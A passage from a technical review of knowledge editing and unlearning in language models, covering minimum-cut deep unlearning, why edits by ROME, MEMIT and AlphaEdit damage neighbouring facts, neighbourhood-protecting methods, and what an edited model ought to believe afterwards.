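For each model, the team chose as targets the 100 facts with the most supporting paths in the reference graph. They compared three lists of facts to remove: the targets alone, the targets plus every fact in the supporting graphs that the search had found, and the targets plus only the facts in the minimum cuts. The minimum cuts added 136 facts for Qwen and 132 for Gemma, while the full graphs added 516 and 539.

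To measure success, they took the supporting paths in the reference graph and compared the confidence in the weakest fact on each, $C(P)$, before and after training:

$$s(P) = 1 - \frac{C_{after}(P)}{C_{before}(P)}$$

A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong or answers "Unknown". The effectiveness score averages $s(P)$ over the paths for each target and then over the targets. For locality, they used facts near each target. These are the results for NPO with a retain set:

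| Model | Facts to remove | Number | Effectiveness | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| | Targets and full graphs | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| | Targets and minimum cuts | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| | Targets and full graphs | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| | Targets and minimum cuts | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

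On Qwen, the minimum cuts achieved 84% of the full graphs' improvement with about a sixth of the loss in locality. On Gemma, they achieved only about a third of the improvement. The incomplete search may explain part of the weaker result on Gemma, since the reference graph contained many paths that DUMIC did not find.

Across all five training methods and both models, training on the minimum cuts scored higher on effectiveness than training on the targets alone. On Qwen, it also did less damage to nearby facts than training on the full graphs in every case. With plain gradient ascent on Gemma, training on the full graphs gave perfect effectiveness, but locality and a test of reasoning both fell to zero. A model that answers every question wrongly fails on every path, so it gets the same effectiveness score as a model from which the fact was successfully removed.

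### How much depends on which facts are chosen?

A longer list also gives the training more examples, which might by itself weaken the supporting facts. Wang and colleagues checked this on Qwen by enlarging the target-only training set to 236 examples. For NPO with a retain set, effectiveness rose from 0.555 to 0.716, and it was 0.883 with the minimum cuts. Extra examples about the same targets account for about half of that improvement, and for between a third and three quarters with the other four methods. The rest seems to come from training on supporting facts, but locality was lower with the minimum cuts in every comparison.

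This control doesn't test the minimum cut itself. To do that, the team would need to compare it with an equal number of supporting facts picked at random from the same graphs, or with a cut that ignores confidence. Otherwise, almost any 136 supporting facts might have done about as well. When Liu and colleagues edited coding assistants, randomly picked matrices gave most of the improvement.

The confidence weights may have had little influence anyway. Every fact in the graph has already passed a confidence test, so the weights can't differ much. Wang and colleagues use entropy for this test and calculate that a limit of 0.5 bits would leave only facts with a confidence of at least 0.89. Under such a limit, the cut with the lowest total weight would nearly always be the one with the fewest facts. A looser limit of 1 bit allows confidences down to 0.5, so the weights can differ more.

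Effectiveness also fell as the number of targets grew. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen, it was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, effectiveness dropped from 0.996 to 0.485. The team added targets in order of how many supporting paths they had, so the later targets differed from the earlier ones, and the search may have covered the later ones less well. A request to remove one claim would avoid the problem of having many targets, but the experiment doesn't include such a request.

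### Training removes more, or less, than the list says

The minimum cut produces a list of facts, and a separate training method then has to remove them. If training were precise, adding more facts to that list would always weaken the supporting paths at least as much. But on Gemma, gradient ascent with a retain set was less effective with the longer list. After one pass through the data, effectiveness was 0.208 when targeting the full graphs and 0.491 when targeting only the minimum cuts. The reasoning score fell from 0.814 to 0.106 with the full graphs and to 0.590 with the cuts. The model's losses evidently depended on much more than the choice of facts.

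The type of training mattered just as much on Qwen. When the team trained only LoRA matrices on the minimum cuts, effectiveness ranged from 0.789 for gradient ascent to −0.051 (a slight net rise in confidence) for NPO with a retain set. NPO with a retain set had reached 0.883 on the same facts when the team trained all the weights.

The amount of training also varied, because the team chose when to stop each run by checking a separate set of facts. On Gemma, for example, plain gradient ascent ran for two passes on the targets alone but only one pass on the minimum cuts. This probably helps explain why the minimum cuts left slightly more nearby facts intact (0.905 compared with 0.888), despite having more than twice as many facts to remove.

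Removing the fewest facts from a list therefore doesn't guarantee the smallest change to the model. Deleting two sentences from a belief base leaves the rest in place, but training a model against two facts can change others, so an engineer has to test whether the model still has them. Both numbers in the table above include errors from the training method.

### What the scores leave out

The effectiveness score measures whether the model has lost supporting facts. DUMIC trains the model against such facts, so it has an obvious advantage on this score over methods that don't, even though training used plain sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions about a separately built graph. The score also leaves out the target itself, whereas Wei and colleagues had a judge try to infer the target from what the model still knew.

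An average over paths can also hide a failed removal. If training breaks nine of a target's ten supporting paths and leaves the tenth unchanged, the target scores 0.9, but the model may still be able to infer the claim from the tenth path. Strict deep removal requires every path to fall below a set level of confidence. The share of targets that meet this requirement would be more useful than the average.

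Locality counts changes in facts near each target but excludes the target's own supporting graph, so removing facts from that graph does not directly lower a method's score. This favours removing full graphs, which makes the poor locality of that approach more striking. However, a fact that supports one target may also be a neighbour of another, so some of the measured damage could come from removing facts that were on the list to remove.

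### Confidence is a poor measure of what a fact is worth

DUMIC uses the model's confidence in a fact as the penalty for losing it, which in effect treats confidence as entrenchment. This is practical because one can measure confidence the same way for any fact. But a model can be very sure of a minor character's eye colour and less sure of who somebody's mother is, even though losing the fact about the mother would matter more to most users.

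The rule also weighs each fact in isolation. In the example above, the lowest-weight cut removed the facts identifying both of Ron's parents. That would also remove the grounds for inferring his other siblings and his grandparents, but the calculation doesn't count this loss. An engineer could account for it by estimating what else follows from each fact and adding that to the fact's weight, or by minimising lost answers directly, as in the database problem. Freire and colleagues also allow for records that nobody may delete. DUMIC could do something similar by giving protected facts a very high weight, though the engineer would have to decide which facts to protect.

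When a claim is false, the weights may even favour the wrong facts. A model that has wrongly learned that a man committed a crime may be very confident in some of the errors that support this claim. A rule that spares high-confidence facts would keep those errors and remove true facts in which the model is less confident. The Harry Potter experiment can't show whether this happens, because its targets and reference graph both come from the novels, and the models' answers count as correct only if they match the novels.

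### Inferences that are not chains

People can also work out a claim without following a chain of fact triples from its subject to its object. Every student at Hogwarts belongs to one of four houses, so if a model rules out three of them for a student, people can infer that the student belongs to the fourth. Cutting every chain from the student to the house would not prevent this inference.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested several kinds of reasoning on data that included the Harry Potter books. Their questions require a removed fact as a step towards another answer, which is the opposite direction from DUMIC's paths, but the results show how much the form of an inference matters. NPO removed 65.9% of Qwen3-32B's original accuracy on questions that follow a chain, but only 15.9% on questions that work by elimination. The task vector method removed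 63.5% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's original accuracy on chains and 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence to a false premise.

Chains weren't always the easiest form to block. RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal vectors for the material it should forget, reduced Llama's accuracy by 33.0% on chains and by 81.3% on elimination. Qian and colleagues conclude that tests limited to direct questions and chains can greatly overestimate how much a model has forgotten. DUMIC's search, cut and effectiveness score are all built on chains, so they would miss a claim that survives in another form.

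## Why do edits change facts they were not meant to touch?

Removing the right facts can still change others, as the Harry Potter experiment showed. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit also disturb neighbouring facts. Some of these side effects follow from how a model stores facts, one comes from a mistake in ROME's published code, and others appear only after hundreds of edits.

### Facts that share directions

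When ROME changes what a layer returns for one key, it also changes the output for other keys that overlap with it. A layer has only a few thousand dimensions and helps to recall far more facts than that, so the keys for those facts can't all be at right angles to each other. Overlapping keys need not belong to related topics, so an edit to a fact about politics could change an answer about music.

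Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, estimate the overlap before anyone makes an edit. Their score, CLaRE, runs the model on the prompt for each fact and takes the vector at the last token of the subject. It reads this vector at the last of the layers that causal tracing marks as important for recall, which is layer 9 in Llama3 8B. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors for two facts, then

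$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each fact needs a single forward pass, which can stop at the chosen layer. Causal tracing isn't strictly necessary, because a layer one third of the way through the network predicted side effects almost as well.

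An older method, GradSim, calculates a gradient for each fact, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect the model's answer. It then takes the cosine between the gradients of two facts. This seems closer to what an edit does, but each gradient is as large as the model. For one fact in Llama3, GradSim handles about 32 gigabytes, while CLaRE stores 16 kilobytes.

Baser and colleagues compared the scores by editing one fact in each of 1,000 pairs and measuring how much the other changed. The table gives the rank correlations between score and side effect in Llama3, as ranges over five editing methods.

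| Measure of the side effect | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of the original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Distance between the old and new scores of all tokens | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE also did better with every editing method on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The absolute figures are probably too high, though, because the team picked pairs to cover a wide range of side effects, which tends to raise a correlation. Most pairs of facts would show hardly any effect. A second table, supposedly for the same pairs, gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama3 on the second measure, which is still well above GradSim.

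Side effects were small for pairs of facts that scored below about 0.7 and rose steeply above that. Most pairs among the 11,427 facts the team collected score between 0.2 and 0.6, but some facts have many close neighbours. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen scores above 0.7 with 1,257 others. One cluster in the same model contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links connect facts about different subjects. A locality test that covers only the edited subject would miss most of these links.

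A high score doesn't guarantee damage. When the team changed Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, although the two facts score 0.88. Some of the other effects they call "minimal" are larger. When they changed Germany's official language to English in Llama3, the log-probability of Polish as Poland's official language changed by 1.43. If these are natural logarithms, that is about a fourfold change in probability.

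### A ring that loses its shape

Pairwise overlap doesn't explain why editing a few facts can also make a model worse at reasoning. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied how a model arranges many related facts at once. They placed 2,048 invented entities in three different ring-shaped orders and trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on facts about them. Each fact names the entity one to four places away from another, in one direction around one of the rings.

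The model learned between 94% and 99% of these facts, depending on the ring, and could combine them to answer questions it had not been trained on. When the researchers projected its internal vectors into two dimensions, the entities formed a ring.

They then used ROME to give an entity a wrong neighbour. The distance of such an edit is the number of places between the old answer and the new one. To measure how much the arrangement changed, they computed the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before the edit ($D_0$) and after it ($D_*$):

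$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_0\|}{\|D_0\|}$$

These are the averages for a ring that the team did not edit and that ROME was supposed to protect:

| Distance of the edit | Loss of accuracy (points) | Distortion $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 27.28 |

Moving an answer by one place did little harm, but moving it by two destroyed most of the model's knowledge about another ring. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes reduced accuracy by about 22 points on average. Among those corrections, distortion accounted for 90.5% of the variation in lost accuracy.

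The losses are so large partly because the model is tiny, so one edited matrix makes up a big share of it. The team also ran a milder test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose vectors for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to change 36 statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of September", moving every answer one, two or three months earlier. As the shift grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a reasoning exam fell gradually.

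Nishi and colleagues think the loss of shape causes the loss of accuracy, though they don't claim to have proved it. But a more distant answer probably needs a larger change in the weights, and that change could distort the ring and ruin the answers without one causing the other.

The choice of new object seems to matter. Changing the Space Needle's location to Tacoma might disturb a model less than changing it to Paris, but people would be less likely to notice the error.

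### One division that can ruin a model

In 2024, researchers were puzzled that a single ROME edit sometimes wrecked a whole model. The cause was a division. ROME scales its change by dividing by $(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*$. This number is always positive if both vectors are the same key, because of how ROME builds $C$. As *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports, however, the published code mixed two kinds of key. One was the average over random passages that end with the subject, $k_*$, and the other was the key from the bare prompt, here $k'$. In effect the code divided by

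$$(C^{-1}k_*)^T k'$$

which can be close to zero. In the two-number example, $C^{-1}k_*$ was (2/3, −1/3) and the correct denominator was 2/3. If the bare prompt had produced the key (0.5, 0.99), the denominator would have been about 0.0033, and the same gap would have led to a change 200 times as large.

The two keys can differ sharply when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because that token has no text before it in the bare prompt but always follows a random passage in the averaged version.

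Benz and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 XL with three edits that earlier studies hadn't used. One edit moved China to Antarctica, using a prompt that began with "China", which is a single token. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold, and the denominator and the size of the weight change were each off by a factor of about a thousand. Nothing unusual happened with the other two edits. One made Paris the capital of Germany, using a prompt with "Germany" in the middle. The other changed Sri Lanka's location, using a prompt that began with the country's name, which takes several tokens.

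Using one kind of key throughout solves the problem. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), the worst perplexity after edits known to cause collapse in three models was between about 10,600 and 26,100 with the original code and between 33 and 71 with consistent keys. Edits made with the corrected version in *Rebuilding ROME* carried over to paraphrases better than those made with the original, though they succeeded slightly less often on the edited prompts. When Benz and colleagues applied that version to the China edit, all their measurements returned to normal.

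We can learn little from this failure about how models store facts, but it can distort comparisons that rely on the old code. MEMIT avoids it because its formula for a single edit divides by $1 + k^TC_0^{-1}k$, which is never less than 1.

### Damage that adds up

MEMIT has trouble with long sequences of edits instead. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. When they applied the edits in sequence with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the success rate fell sharply after 2,000 edits, and the model became much worse at telling positive texts from negative ones. When they solved for all 10,000 edits in one batch, the model kept both the new facts and its general ability.

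They explain the difference by how far the weights can drift. MEMIT computes each edit without regard to earlier ones. Each can therefore add a change of up to some fixed size, and the limit on the total grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit includes the keys of earlier edits in the matrix that it inverts. That matrix keeps growing, so the limit on edit number $t$ shrinks roughly as $1/t$, and the total grows like

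$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{t} \approx \log t$$

A batch solution multiplies the sum of the requested changes by the inverse of a similar matrix. Both the sum and the matrix grow in proportion to the number of edits, so the result levels off. Liu and colleagues derive a sequential update that matches the batch solution after every edit, apart from rounding errors. It needs only the current weights, the original weights and a running total of the keys.

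Their argument assumes the keys are fixed, but an edit to one layer changes the keys that later layers receive. It also gives upper limits on drift, which is only a rough guide to damage, as Shenfeld and colleagues showed in their clothing and digits experiment.

The direction of an edit matters as well as its size. A model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a small change in a direction with little variation is large compared with the signal already there. Its measurements also show that these directions shift quickly as edits accumulate. A method that measures only once which directions to protect may therefore end up protecting the wrong ones.

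The number of edits that a model can take depends on the model, the method and the kind of edit:

- In models that fill in masked tokens, ROME's locality score fell from 100% after one edit to about 67% after ten, then recovered to about 73% after 100, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).
- In a test that inserted whole passages of text into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two editing methods, AnyEdit and RECT, brought the model's scores on three language tasks close to zero after 100 edits, as *ManiEdit* (2026) reports.
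- In two versions of Qwen3-VL, which handles images and text, two kinds of fine-tuning collapsed at 250 edits. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy had already dropped sharply by 50.
- *HiEdit* (2026) puts the sharp decline of competing methods at 5,000 edits and says that its own method remains strong at 20,000.
- Cai and colleagues, who edit a separate table of n-gram vectors, kept over 96% of the model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits.

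The best results mostly come from papers that introduce the method in question, and the tests differ too much to rank the methods.

### Models that pass the usual tests

The standard tests can miss this kind of damage completely. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of the combinations fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even though every edit still counted as successful and locality looked normal. In one of the three, AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the MMLU score dropped from 62.75% to 27.5%.

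This may explain why the same model never gave the new answer when Li and colleagues had it write freely after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. A collapsed model can still rank one name above another in a test that compares probabilities. But Anand used fewer text samples than usual to estimate which keys to protect, and that may have contributed to the collapse.

Other models kept their exam scores but got worse in a way the exam didn't measure. Anand gave them documents that contradicted facts nobody had edited, and measured whether they were more confident in the choices they got right. After 1,000 cautious LoRA edits, Qwen's exam score was unchanged, but its confidence was a much poorer guide to whether its choices were right. Random weight changes of a similar size had almost no such effect. When Qwen had to answer from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents, its accuracy fell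 from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT edits.

Anand also could not trace the harm to one layer. MEMIT had changed five matrices, and applying any one of the changes alone did almost nothing, so testing each layer's edit separately would have made all five seem safe. Undoing any one of them repaired only about half of the damage.

The damage also depended on the order of the edits, varying by a factor of three when the same 1,000 LoRA edits were applied to Mistral-7B in three different orders. An engineer who measures an edit's side effects on an unedited model can't assume that the edit will have the same side effects after many others.

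### What the training data ties together

Overlap between facts must come from training, but nobody can inspect all of a large model's training text to find which facts it linked. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) therefore trained models with 31 million weights on invented triples in an invented vocabulary. They compared three kinds of data.

In the first, all facts were independent. Each of the 120,000 subjects had six relations, and the object for each relation was chosen at random from 400 options. The model learned 95% of these facts. ROME succeeded in about 95% of single edits and left the rest of the model largely intact.

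In the second case, the object of one relation completely determined the object of another. ROME always changed the first fact, and the second changed with it 90% of the time. The model had linked the two facts, but an edit could still change the first without the second.

The third contained chains of facts, such as a person works at a company, the company is in a city, and the person lives in that city. Editing the person's employer had practically no effect on the city where the model said they lived. The model seems to have memorised the cities instead of deriving them. It could learn only about 80,000 subjects accurately, although deriving the cities would have needed almost no extra capacity.

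Editing a fact usually changed other facts that had always varied together with it, but did not change facts that followed from it only through a chain of inference. Side effects therefore appear to depend on how training led the model to store the facts, and logical connections are a poor guide to which other facts will change.

Larger edits did more harm. When Iofinova and Alistarh tried to make the model forget a whole relation by giving every subject the same object, accuracy on other facts fell to between 70% and 80%. This surprised them, because the model could have learned to give that one answer whenever the relation came up, without changing its other answers.

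The best weights to train also depended on the number of edits. Training fewer layers left more of the other facts intact when there was one edit, but for ten different edits it generally helped to train more layers, especially the last one. These results come from a six-layer model that was near its capacity for storing facts and was not trained on natural language. Larger models may have more room to keep facts apart, and real text repeats some facts more often than others.

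### Protecting the neighbours

AlphaEdit's null-space constraint addresses overlap most directly, because it allows only changes that don't affect a sample of protected keys. It helps in many tests, but the sample may not include the facts closest to a particular edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such facts in GPT-J. For each edit, it listed nearby facts that should change with it and others that should stay the same.

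| Method | Should change, and did | Should stay, but the model lost them |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

AlphaEdit lost more of the facts it should have kept than any other method in the table. GLAME, which plans its edits with a knowledge graph, did best in both columns, so carrying an edit over to related facts doesn't have to mean losing more of the others.

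Huang and colleagues also checked which properties of a neighbourhood correlated with damage. The clearest correlate was density, meaning how tightly the facts that should stay are packed together. Losses also rose when those facts had keys close to the edited fact's key. How strongly two facts move together in the weights predicted wanted changes better than it predicted damage, which fits GradSim's weak performance. These findings are only correlations in GPT-J, because the team couldn't vary the neighbourhoods at will.

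Their remedy, JNO (Joint Neighborhood Optimization), plans the new values for an edit and its related facts together. With $k_i$ as the key of each fact to change and $v_i$ as its planned value, JNO minimises

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first term makes the new objects likely. The second limits how far each value moves, with a larger penalty when $d_i$ is high. Here $d_i$ is the greatest similarity between the fact's key and the key of any neighbour that should stay unchanged. The third keeps two values close when their keys are close ($s_{ij}$ is large), because one matrix can't easily map nearly identical keys to very different values.

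Before changing the weights, JNO checks whether the planned values make the new objects likely. If they don't, it rejects the edit. Otherwise, it applies an update like AlphaEdit's.

The team made 839 edits to LLaMA3 8B and scored two kinds of facts that should have survived:

| Version | Edit success | Surviving facts, first kind | Surviving facts, second kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival in each column | 99.2 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
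| JNO | 96.2 | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| JNO without the second term | 94.8 | 56.1 | 44.6 |
| JNO without refusals | 98.9 | 66.5 | 57.2 |

The second term clearly matters, but removing all of it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from $d_i$. Just keeping the values close to the old ones might provide most of that benefit. A fairer test would keep the penalty and set every $d_i$ to zero.

JNO refused only 3.7% of the requests, but this raised both survival scores by about six points. If every request counts equally, sparing the neighbours of the refused edits can't explain a gain that large. When they weren't refused, those edits probably also damaged answers about other requests. Refusing a few bad edits may therefore protect a model while giving up few corrections, but each refusal leaves in place the false claim that someone wanted removed.

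The method also depends on somebody listing the right neighbours. In an audit, about 90% of the neighbourhoods had no errors. But these lists follow known relations between facts, so they would miss most of the links in GPT-J's cluster of 397 subjects. Baser and colleagues suggest using such clusters to choose which facts to protect, but they haven't built this into an editing method.

### Predicted damage as a cost

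Usually an engineer has no choice about which fact to edit, and can only choose what to protect. Deep removal is different, because several sets of facts may do the job. DUMIC picks the set with the lowest total confidence, and one could replace confidence with predicted damage. A simple version would give each candidate fact $t$ the cost

$$c(t) = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{facts to keep}} w_j\,\max\big(0,\; \text{CLaRE}(t,j) - 0.7\big)$$

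where $w_j$ is the importance of fact $j$. Unlike confidence, this cost depends on what else the model might lose along with a fact.

Adding up the risks of removing each fact can mislead, however, because facts can share neighbours, which are then counted more than once. In the example of Camila's family, suppose for simplicity that the risk is just the number of close neighbours. The fact about Wyatt's father has 20. The two statements about the marriage have 12 each, which adds up to 24, but if they share ten neighbours, removing both puts only 14 facts at risk. A minimum cut adds the risk for each fact separately, so it would wrongly remove the fact about the father. When there are only a few candidate sets, it is easy to compare the total risk of each set directly.

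CLaRE also can't distinguish between facts about the same subject when the prompts open with that subject. Attention never draws on later tokens, so the vector at the subject's last token is the same whatever relation follows. Any two facts about Camila would then score 1, even if one were more at risk from an edit. Putting the relation first avoids the tie but makes the score depend on the wording.

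The score also doesn't account for the new object, although the ring experiments suggest that the distance between the new and old objects matters a lot. Baser and colleagues tested the score only on methods that replace facts by solving for new MLP weights, whereas DUMIC removes facts by training, often updating all the weights. Gradient similarity might be more useful for DUMIC, since training moves the weights along gradients.

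Overlap between the target claim and a supporting fact can help the engineer, because removing one may also weaken the other. Only overlap with facts worth keeping should count against a candidate.

For now, the score seems better suited to choosing which facts to protect and test than to choosing which to remove. Researchers could test its use for removal directly on Wu and colleagues' invented families, because many facts there have several minimal removal sets. They would remove the set with the lowest predicted damage, the set with the highest and a random set, each from a fresh copy of the model with the same training method. They would then count the other facts each copy had lost.

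## What should the model believe once the claim is gone?

An engineer editing a model has to know which answers should change and which should stay the same. Replacing a claim gives the engineer a starting point. If the model is edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, it should also stop describing the tower as American. Removing the claim that the tower is in Seattle gives much less guidance, because it rules out only one city.

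In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers haven't defined what an edited model ought to believe. They list 12 open problems, several of which are worst when an edit removes a claim without supplying a new answer.

### One denial, many possible worlds

Hase and colleagues point out that denying a true claim often leaves it unclear what to believe instead. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in several other places, and there would be little reason to prefer one. The same problem arises if someone learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to the actual one, but here it's hard to say which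 world that is.

Some removals leave a definite answer. When a relation has several objects, deleting one leaves the rest. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 questions about edits to such lists. In an invented example, an edit removes John from a list of Microsoft's managers, adds two new names and keeps Smith. An empty list can also be an answer. If a model's list of a man's convictions contains only an invented murder, deleting it leaves "none", provided the model treats the list as complete.

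In other cases, the right answer depends on what else the reasoner believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple is evidence for it. The strength of this evidence depends on how many objects the observer thinks remain unseen. If the apple was the last one, it settles the question, but if there are billions more, it is almost no evidence. Similarly, a model that still associates the Space Needle with Washington State has some reason to guess Tacoma, while a model without that association has none. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had considered a model's background beliefs when judging its answers.

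Edit requests also lack context. A typical one pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and gives no source or evidence, so a person who heard it would wonder whether the speaker was joking or lying. Removal requests lack the same information, and the right result depends on it. The model should deny a claim that is false, be unsure about one that is unproven, and not disclose one that is true but private.

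Even "unsure" is hard to specify, because a model can express it in two ways. It can assign an answer a probability of 80%, or it can write "I am 80% sure" with a probability of 100%. An edit that lowers the answer's probability may leave the model's wording as confident as before.

### Believer, simulator or database

All this assumes that a model has beliefs to revise, and it might. Developers train chatbots on human ratings that reward truthful and consistent answers, and some philosophers think this training is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. An engineer who agrees with them should treat the target claim, its supporting facts and its consequences as one system, and edit whichever associations make that system consistent again.

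A model might instead be a simulator, which learned from many authors and imitates whichever one fits the context. Any beliefs then belong to the simulated author, so an edit without context doesn't specify whose beliefs should change. The engineer might edit only the associations that are active when the model answers as a helpful assistant, and let it still write characters who hold the old view. But if a chatbot has falsely accused a man of murder, a simulated tabloid reporter would have to stop repeating the accusation too, so the engineer would need to test the edit with several characters.

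On a third view, the model is a database. A database doesn't aim to be consistent, so its maintainers are responsible for any contradictions. The engineer would then edit only the associations on a list, and whoever wrote the list would have to include any supporting facts that reveal the claim.

Nobody knows how far training for truthfulness has moved current models from imitating text to holding beliefs, so a failed edit is hard to interpret. The editing method could be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be accurately imitating inconsistent text. Hase and colleagues add that training rarely gives a model practice at revising its beliefs, since the text and the ratings stay fixed. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect a few training steps towards "Paris" to make the model rationally revise its other beliefs to match.

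### A test against an ideal reasoner

To get a clear standard, the team built a small world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, and wrote them up as 1.26 million short documents totalling 204 million tokens. Some facts make others likely. For example, where people studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. The documents contain some errors, such as the wrong school for a person, but the most probable answer is also the most frequent one. The team then trained an 83-million-weight transformer from scratch on five passes through the documents, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

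The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model that counts sentences. If $n_o$ is the number of sentences that give object $o$ for a subject $s$ and relation $r$, then

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

For a fact that depends on another, such as an occupation $o_d$ that depends on a school $o_u$, it averages over the possible schools:

$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

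The team treated an edit as extra sentences and added either 1,000 of them or just enough to give the new object a probability of 0.95.

In an example with invented numbers, the documents place Arthur at the first of three schools seven times, at the second once and at the third never. The ideal reasoner gives the schools probabilities of 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. If 70%, 20% and 10% of their students become architects, the probability that Arthur is an architect is about 0.55. An edit then moves him to the third school. It takes 189 extra sentences placing him there to raise that school's probability to 0.95, and the probability that he is an architect falls to about 0.13.

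Hase and colleagues made 5,000 such edits to the language model by training a rank-one LoRA update to its second MLP matrices. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the ideal reasoner's. The last two columns cover only the edits that should have changed another answer about the same subject.

| Question | All edits, before | All edits, after | Other answer should change, before | Other answer should change, after |
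|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Another fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Same relation, another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Another relation, another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

The edits always worked on the edited prompt and hardly affected other subjects. But where another fact about the same subject should have changed, the model was right only 1% of the time. One edit changed the school of Grace Stone Coates, which in this world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model didn't make that change. The simplest explanation for the 1% is that the model nearly always kept its old answer. A locality test that included her occupation among the facts to protect would have counted keeping the old answer as a success.

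The model also failed at simpler inferences. After it learned that Coates had gone to the new school, it still didn't accept the sentence stating that this was true.

Hase and colleagues warn that their small model could memorise the documents but lacked some basic logical skills, and they think edits to a larger model might work better.

The standard also ignores what the documents say about Arthur's own occupation. Its formula uses his school and the careers of other people who went there. This suits an artificial world in which every sentence about his job is a fresh draw that depends on his school. In the real world, someone who had read many times that Arthur was an architect, and then learned that he had gone to a different college, would reasonably still believe that he was an architect. The 1% therefore shows that the model didn't follow the artificial world's rules, but it is weaker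 evidence that the model failed to reason sensibly.

### Can larger models carry an edit further?

In 2023, Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, had already tested whether edits reach the facts that follow from them. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits, with questions about facts up to two steps away. By "ripple effects" they mean downstream consequences, not side effects. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then checks six things:

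- Nicholas's siblings now include Prince.
- The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Nicholas.
- The edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Prince's sister Tyka Nelson is still his sibling.
- Prince's mother is still the same person.

The team tested three editing methods on five models. The methods could change a single fact but did badly on most of the six checks. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better, and edits to facts about well-known entities led to more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, got the best scores. The models could therefore draw some of these inferences from text even when they didn't draw them from edited weights.

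Scores on RippleEdits are hard to compare because the original procedure includes follow-up questions only for edits that succeeded. When *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reused the benchmark with 100 edits, the number of edits that counted toward the score ranged from 18 to 99, depending on the model and method.

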